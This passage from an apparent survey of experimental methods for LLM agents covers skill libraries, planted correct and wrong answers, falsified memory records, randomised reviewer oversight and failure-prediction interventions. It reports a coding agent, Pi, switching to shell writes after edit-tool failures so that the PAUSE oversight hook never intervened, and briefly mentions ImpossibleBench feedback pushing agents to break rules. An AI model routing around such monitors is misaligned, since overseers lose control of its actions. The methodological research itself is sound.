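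The repeated runs by Hajimiri and colleagues give a rough idea of how many flips to expect when nothing changes. On the shopping site, their plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at least once in three runs on 46.5% of tasks and all three times on 27.8%, so 18.7% had mixed results. If we pick two of the three runs at random, a task with mixed results shows a success followed by a failure one third of the time, so identical agents would produce such flips on about 6.2% of all tasks. The figures for the other two models are 3.9% and 5.2%. Tank and Nama used different tasks, but these figures suggest that much of the 7.4% could be chance.

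An experimenter needs many runs of each task to estimate the share of tasks that a module harms. If the success rate on a task drops from 60% to 40% with 20 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the drop is still about ±30 points. Zhang suggests reporting both the share of tasks that the module has almost certainly made worse and the share that it may have made worse. The true share lies between them. Zhang found no study that had reported either.

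Tank and Nama also studied why tasks flipped, and argue that skill descriptions can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. In their main example, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to calculate a moving average of a customs-duty rate. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the three libraries, it incorrectly answered 38.757% without ever opening a skill. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which may have led the agent to use a different set of figures.

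The runs with the three libraries are all compared with the same single run without skills, so the repeated result may come from chance in that one run. If the agent usually answers 38.757% even without skills but happened to get it right that time, all three comparisons would show an apparent regression. Rerunning the agent without skills would show whether this happened. Tank and Nama recommend adding an arm in which the agent can see the skill descriptions but not open the skills.

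A similar doubt applies to the agent with GPT-5.4-mini. It opened a skill on at most 1% of spreadsheet tasks, yet it showed 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 regressions with each library. Tank and Nama count these gains as evidence that descriptions help, but we would expect roughly as many from running the same agent again.

The three libraries raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on spreadsheets by 11.0 to 12.0 points. These were the only three of the 18 comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

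Some regressions were scoring errors, because the grading program couldn't evaluate certain spreadsheet functions and marked correct formulas as wrong. In one task, the agents with and without skills wrote equally correct formulas, but the program could evaluate only the one written without skills. In the arms with skills, 226 of the 663 formula tasks marked as failed were actually correct. An error like this biases a contrast if the intervention changes how often it occurs.

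### Whether the agent uses the information

An agent may open a useful document and still ignore it. Luo and Peng's experiment with added answers, described earlier, tests whether an agent's success depends on something it came across during the run. The CLEAN condition adds nothing, GOLD adds the correct answer and SHAM adds a wrong one. Suppose the success rates are 60% in GOLD, 40% in CLEAN and 35% in SHAM. The correct answer then raises success by 20 points and the wrong answer lowers it by 5, which together make up the 25-point gap between GOLD and SHAM.

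In a harder version, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources. One linked the question to an arbitrary code, and the other gave the answer for that code. Success in GOLD was still 11.8 and 14.6 points higher than in SHAM for the two models they tested. A simple detector that looked for a single source covering both the question and the agent's answer no longer worked. More often than not, it scored runs that depended on the added answer lower than honest successes.

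Added answers can also hide differences between models. Qwen2.5-32B did 5.0 points better than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B without them, but 0.6 points worse when the correct answer was available. The 0.6-point difference is too small to show that the order had reversed.

These contrasts show that the agents use an answer when they find one, but not whether their usual searches help, since those searches rarely turn up a sentence that states the answer. An experimenter could test this by blocking the searches in the CLEAN condition.

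In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent uses past experiments. The agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, had to choose one of 96 configurations for a classifier. It received the scores of eight earlier trials, ran three of its own, and submitted its choice for a final test. The experimenters altered the record of the eight trials by reassigning the scores to different configurations, moving intact records to new positions in the list, or renaming the configurations consistently. For comparison, they had a random search try three configurations and submit the best one observed.

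| Record of earlier trials | Final score, agent | Final score, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.618 | 0.610 |
| Scores reassigned | 0.359 | 0.443 |
| Records reordered | 0.617 | not reported |
| Configurations renamed | 0.619 | not reported |

The agent clearly uses the scores, and it matters which configuration each score belongs to. Reassigning the scores lowered the agent's result by 0.259, even though it could run three fresh experiments. Neither the order of the records nor the names made much difference.

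The agent did only 0.008 better than random search with the true record, so its choice of experiments added very little. With the false record, it did 0.084 worse than random search. The agent's large drop mostly measures how much false scores mislead it. Random search also lost 0.167, presumably because it could submit an old configuration with a falsely high score. To measure what the true scores contribute, the experimenters would need an arm in which the agent sees the earlier configurations without their scores.

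Another of their experiments does include an arm without memory. The model chose between four ways of collecting data for a classifier, with or without summaries of past results. In preliminary tests of the summary method they later selected, reassigning the scores changed about seven decisions in ten, beyond the random variation between calls. Yet the average score on new tasks was almost the same with this memory (0.673) as without it (0.669), perhaps because the four options were about equally good.

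Xu and colleagues also tried an agent that fixes bugs by choosing between twelve patches. When it saw true scores from earlier attempts, it passed all the hidden tests on all 24 tasks. When the scores were reassigned, its first choice changed on 60.4% of runs but its final choice changed on 16.7%, and the average hidden-test score fell to 0.875. The agent could test patches itself, so it often recovered from a bad first choice. An agent without any record of earlier attempts might have recovered just as well.

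## Randomised interventions during a run

The customer-support agent mentioned earlier looks up, changes and cancels orders. Suppose a second model can review each action before it takes effect. An experimenter runs every task once with reviews and once without, and finds that reviews raise the success rate by 2 percentage points. Reviews may help a little with every kind of action, or reviewing cancellations may prevent many mistakes while reviewing look-ups causes nearly as many. In the second case, it would be better to review only cancellations.

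To find out when an intervention helps, the experimenter has to vary it at a particular step and make sure that what came before is comparable in both arms. Comparing the two runs of each task isn't enough, because they may have diverged long before the cancellation, by luck or because of an earlier review, and one of them may never reach a cancellation. Keeping only the runs that did reach one brings back the selection problem that arose with skills the agent chose to open.

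### Branching from a saved state

The most direct method is to save the run when the agent proposes a cancellation, then continue several copies with a review and several without. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of a review in that state. *Before the First Edit?* points out that two separately generated runs of the same task can't replace this comparison, because they may not be in the same state when the intervention is due.

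Branching takes many runs. Studying 50 states with 20 copies per arm requires 2,000 continuations and still leaves a wide interval for each state. If an experimenter wants only the average effect over cancellations, it is better to spread the 2,000 continuations over 1,000 states, with one copy per arm, because the average then depends less on which states happened to come up.

The experimenter must also be able to restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including files, databases and other programs. A simulator may allow this, but nobody can return a real customer to an earlier point in a conversation.

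### A coin toss at every step

*Knowing When to Intervene* randomises reviews during a run. Whenever the agent proposes an eligible action, the software holds it, records the history so far, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to review the action. The run then continues to the next eligible action. This design doesn't need saved states. It builds on micro-randomised trials, which health researchers use to test interventions such as phone prompts at many moments in a participant's day.

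Let Hₜ be the recorded history at the t-th eligible point, including the proposed action, and let Aₜ be 1 for a review and 0 for none. Then

P(Aₜ = 1 | Hₜ) = ½

The outcome Y comes at the end of the run. The analysis relies on four assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the run's actual sequence of reviews would produce.
- Given the history, each toss is independent of how the run would turn out with or without a review. The coin guarantees this, whereas someone analysing ordinary logs has to assume it.
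- Every assignment that the analysis asks about had some chance of occurring.
- Reviews in one run don't affect other runs. This would fail if, for example, two runs changed the same customer database.

Because the effect of a review depends on the continuation policy, let Yₜ(a; π) be the outcome if the assignment at point t is a and the rule π decides all later reviews. The effect at history h, which statisticians call a *blip*, is

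b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

To study a group G of similar points, such as all proposed cancellations, the experimenters average the blip over the points that runs with coin tosses reach:

τ(G; π) = E[sum of b(Hₜ; π) over points in G] / E[number of points in G]

They estimate three quantities:

- τ(G; random) is the average effect of one review when a coin still decides the later ones.
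- τ(G; none) is the average effect of one review when no others follow.
- Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(never) is the gain from a whole rule. V(π) is the expected outcome when rule π applies throughout the run, and π_G reviews every action in G and nothing else.

A made-up example shows how they differ. The agent proposes two cancellations in every run and succeeds 50% of the time without reviews. In one version, reviewing either proposal fixes the agent's mistake and raises its success rate to 90%. In the other, the rate rises to 90% only if the reviewer checks both proposals.

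| | One review is enough | Both reviews are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One review, later ones random | 20 points | 20 points |
| One review, none later | 30 points | 10 points |
| Reviewing every cancellation | 40 points | 40 points |

In the version where one review is enough, reviewing the earlier cancellation adds 40 points if no review follows. Reviewing the later one also adds 40, but only in the half of runs where the coin left the earlier one unreviewed, so it adds 20 on average. The mean of 40 and 20 is 30. If a coin decides the later review, half the runs that skip the earlier review get the later one, so reviewing the earlier cancellation adds only 20. All of these figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to review every cancellation needs the 40-point figure.

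### Estimating the effects

When later reviews stay random, a simple estimate is the average outcome after reviewed cancellations minus the average after unreviewed ones. The experimenters reduce the noise with a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the history, giving m₁ with a review and m₀ without. Each proposal then receives a score:

D = m₁ − m₀ + 2A(Y − m₁) − 2(1 − A)(Y − m₀)

The estimate is the average of D over the group. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 60% with a review and 50% without, but the true rates are 70% and 50%. The predictions differ by 10 points. On the half of proposals that get a review, the success rate is on average 10 points higher than predicted. Multiplying this by the factor of 2 and averaging over all proposals adds another 10 points, so the estimate is 20 points, which is the true difference. Because the experimenters know the odds of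 the coin, a poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. They also take the predictions for each run from a model fitted to other runs.

The effect with no later reviews is harder to estimate. If ten eligible points remain, only one run in 1,024 will have no further reviews. The experimenters therefore assume that the blip is a weighted sum of features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposes and whether earlier calls returned errors. They subtract the effects of later reviews from each run's outcome and choose the weights so that the current toss predicts the corrected outcome only through the current review's own effect. This is a *structural nested mean model*, and the fitting method is called g-estimation. If the assumed form is wrong, the estimates can be inaccurate and the intervals can be too narrow.

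The same kind of model can estimate the value of a rule that no run followed from start to finish:

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)]

Here π(Hₜ) is 1 if the rule calls for a review of the action. The formula adds the effect of each review that the rule calls for but the run lacked, and subtracts the effect of each review that the run included but the rule does not call for. In the example where one review is enough, runs with coin tosses succeed 80% of the time. A quarter of these runs have no reviews, and the formula adds 40 percentage points for each of them. The estimated success rate under constant review is therefore 80 + ¼ × 40 = 90%, which is the correct value.

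A long run includes many coin tosses but only one outcome, so the experimenters treat each run, rather than each toss, as an independent unit when they calculate intervals.

### Which reviews helped

The experimenters applied the design to τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The agents were built on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and each agent ran each of 228 tasks ten times. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, saw the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed action but could not query the database. It could approve the action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

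With later reviews still random, the results by type of action were as follows.

| Agent | Proposed action | Estimated effect of a review on success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | All look-ups | Positive |
| GPT-5 nano | Identifying the customer, reading order details | Positive |
| GPT-5 nano | Reading the product catalogue | 95% interval includes zero |
| GPT-5 nano | All changes to the database | Positive |
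| GPT-5 nano | Cancelling an order, changing its items | Positive, 95% intervals above zero |
| GPT-5 nano | Changing the payment | 95% interval includes zero |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All look-ups | Close to zero |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reading account details | Positive, 95% interval above zero |

The Claude Haiku results show how a broad average can hide a benefit. Showing that reviews of payment changes are less useful than reviews of cancellations would require an interval for the difference between the two effects; an interval that includes zero for one of them isn't enough.

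The experimenters checked their estimates of whole rules by simulating the rules directly. They ran GPT-5 nano under nine rules, each reviewing one type of action, with 456 runs per rule. Both methods gave a positive gain over never reviewing for all nine rules. The two 95% intervals overlapped for every rule, and the directly simulated gain fell within the interval of the estimate being checked for eight of the nine. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect small errors, because the direct estimate has an interval of roughly ±6.5 points if about half of the runs succeed and the baseline also has 456 runs.

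In the ToolSandbox benchmark, the agent uses a simulated phone to send messages, set reminders and look things up, and it can earn partial credit. The experimenters collected 3,096 runs per agent and estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of actions. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing an action in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that turns a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

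The timestamp result is tentative. If reviews had no effect anywhere, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero, and this one would include zero after a standard correction for 49 comparisons. *Knowing When to Intervene* recommends testing promising groups in new experiments planned in advance. The intervals are also very wide for tools that the agent seldom proposes.

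The experimenters also used the design on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems, and found that feedback encouraging an agent to break the rules had more effect in some situations than in others.

### What a helpful review says about the agent

If the coin comes up "no review", the agent's own choice goes ahead; otherwise, the action that comes out of the review does. The blip therefore compares what the agent has learned to do at that point with what it would do under this reviewer. A positive effect of review is evidence that the agent's choices at those points are worse than the reviewer's.

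A benefit from review isn't evidence that the agent would do better without proposing cancellations. Suppose the agent often proposes cancelling the wrong order and the reviewer corrects the order number. Reviews then help a great deal, but an agent that never cancelled anything would fail every task that requires a cancellation. To test whether proposing cancellations is useful, the experimenter would have to randomise whether each proposed cancellation is carried out or blocked. The same estimators would work.

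An effect of zero is also ambiguous, because the agent's choices may be good, or the reviewer may approve bad choices or replace them with ones that are no better. When the agent was GPT-5 nano at minimal reasoning effort, the reviewer was a newer model at high effort. A weaker reviewer might well have found less to improve.

The average effect also understates how much the changed actions matter. In τ-bench Retail, an approved action goes ahead as it would have without a review. If the reviewer changes 20% of the proposals and the average effect is 4 points, the average effect of each change is 20 points. The experimenter could measure this directly by asking for the reviewer's verdict before every toss and using the coin to decide whether to apply it. Comparing only the proposals the reviewer wanted to change would be valid because the verdict comes before the toss.

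### Interventions that never arrive

Assigning an intervention doesn't guarantee that the agent receives it. *Before the First Edit?* examined public records from PAUSE, a system that holds a coding agent's first request to edit a source file and gives the agent a plan before it continues. The plan reached an agent called Pi in only 260 of the 500 runs that were supposed to have one. It reached SWE-agent in 465 of 500 runs and OpenHands in 486 of 500.

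PAUSE monitors requests to the editing tool, but Pi can also change files through shell commands. Of the Pi runs in which PAUSE never intervened, 136 ended with changes to an existing Python file. In 90 of these, a request to the editing tool failed and the agent then issued a shell command that appeared to write to the same file.

Pi solved 185 tasks without PAUSE and 215 with it, a difference of 6 percentage points. This is the effect of *assigning* a plan. Comparing only the 260 runs that received a plan with the baseline would select runs by what happened in them. If assignment makes no difference unless a plan arrives, we can divide the overall effect by the delivery rate to get an effect of 6 / 0.52 = 11.5 points in the runs that would receive a plan if assigned one. The division also widens the interval, from about ±6 points to ±12 if we treat the arms as independent.

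*Before the First Edit?* also tested three rules for when to intervene, using 39 constructed actions, 24 of which changed a source file. A rule triggered only by the editor delivered guidance before 3 of the 24 changes. Adding a list of suspicious shell commands raised this to 9. Intervening at every request delivered guidance before all 24, but also before the other 15 actions. In a study that randomises at each step, the rule determines which steps enter the experiment, so the estimated effects don't extend to changes the rule misses.

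### Why predicting failure is not enough

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) intervened when a run seemed likely to fail. They trained a small model to predict failure from the steps of a run so far. On tasks outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would give a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

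None of these interventions raised any of the three agents' average success rate on 100 questions that require combining several facts. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.0% when the software undid its actions, and did no better with warnings. The best of four variants raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% on household tasks that the agents nearly always failed.

Vasudev and colleagues also varied the timing for an agent built on Qwen-3-8B, using the same questions:

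| When the software undid an action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random steps, as often as the predictor would | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When predicted risk exceeded 60% | 51.0% |
| When predicted risk exceeded 70% | 54.0% |

With only 100 questions, the differences between the last four rows could easily be due to chance. The results give little evidence that the predictor timed interventions better than a crude rule. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. When it was interrupted at that point, it often abandoned the answer and began searching.

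To describe the trade-off, let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of the other tasks that fail with it. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, p was about 0.89, r 0.12 and d 0.56, which gives a gain of about 4.5 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot like this before deployment and intervening only if p > d/(r + d).

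That condition just means that the success rate rose in the pilot. With one run per task in each arm, the 95% interval for the change would be about ±11 points, so the pilot could detect a collapse like MiniMax's but couldn't confirm a small gain. Also, d doesn't measure only harm, because it includes chance flips like those in the skill tests. If every task had an 11% chance of success, an intervention that did nothing would have a d of about 89%.

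Even perfect prediction of which runs would fail would have helped only modestly. When Vasudev and colleagues counted interventions only on the runs that had failed without them, the Qwen agent's success rate rose by 7.7 points. Running each question twice and always picking the better answer, which amounts to starting again after every failure, raised it by 11.0 points. This agent therefore gained more from starting again than from being corrected partway through.

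A predictor estimates how likely a run is to fail, but the decision to intervene depends on how much intervening would change that likelihood. Suppose one task fails 95% of the time with or without a review, and another fails 40% of the time without a review and 10% with one. An accurate predictor would flag the first task and not the second, even though a review helps only with the second. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that confusing the difficulty of a task with the failure of a particular run can give a false impression of how suitable a predictor is for intervening during runs. An experimenter could measure the effect of intervening by tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to intervene, whatever the predicted risk, and then estimating the effect separately for low-risk and high-risk steps.
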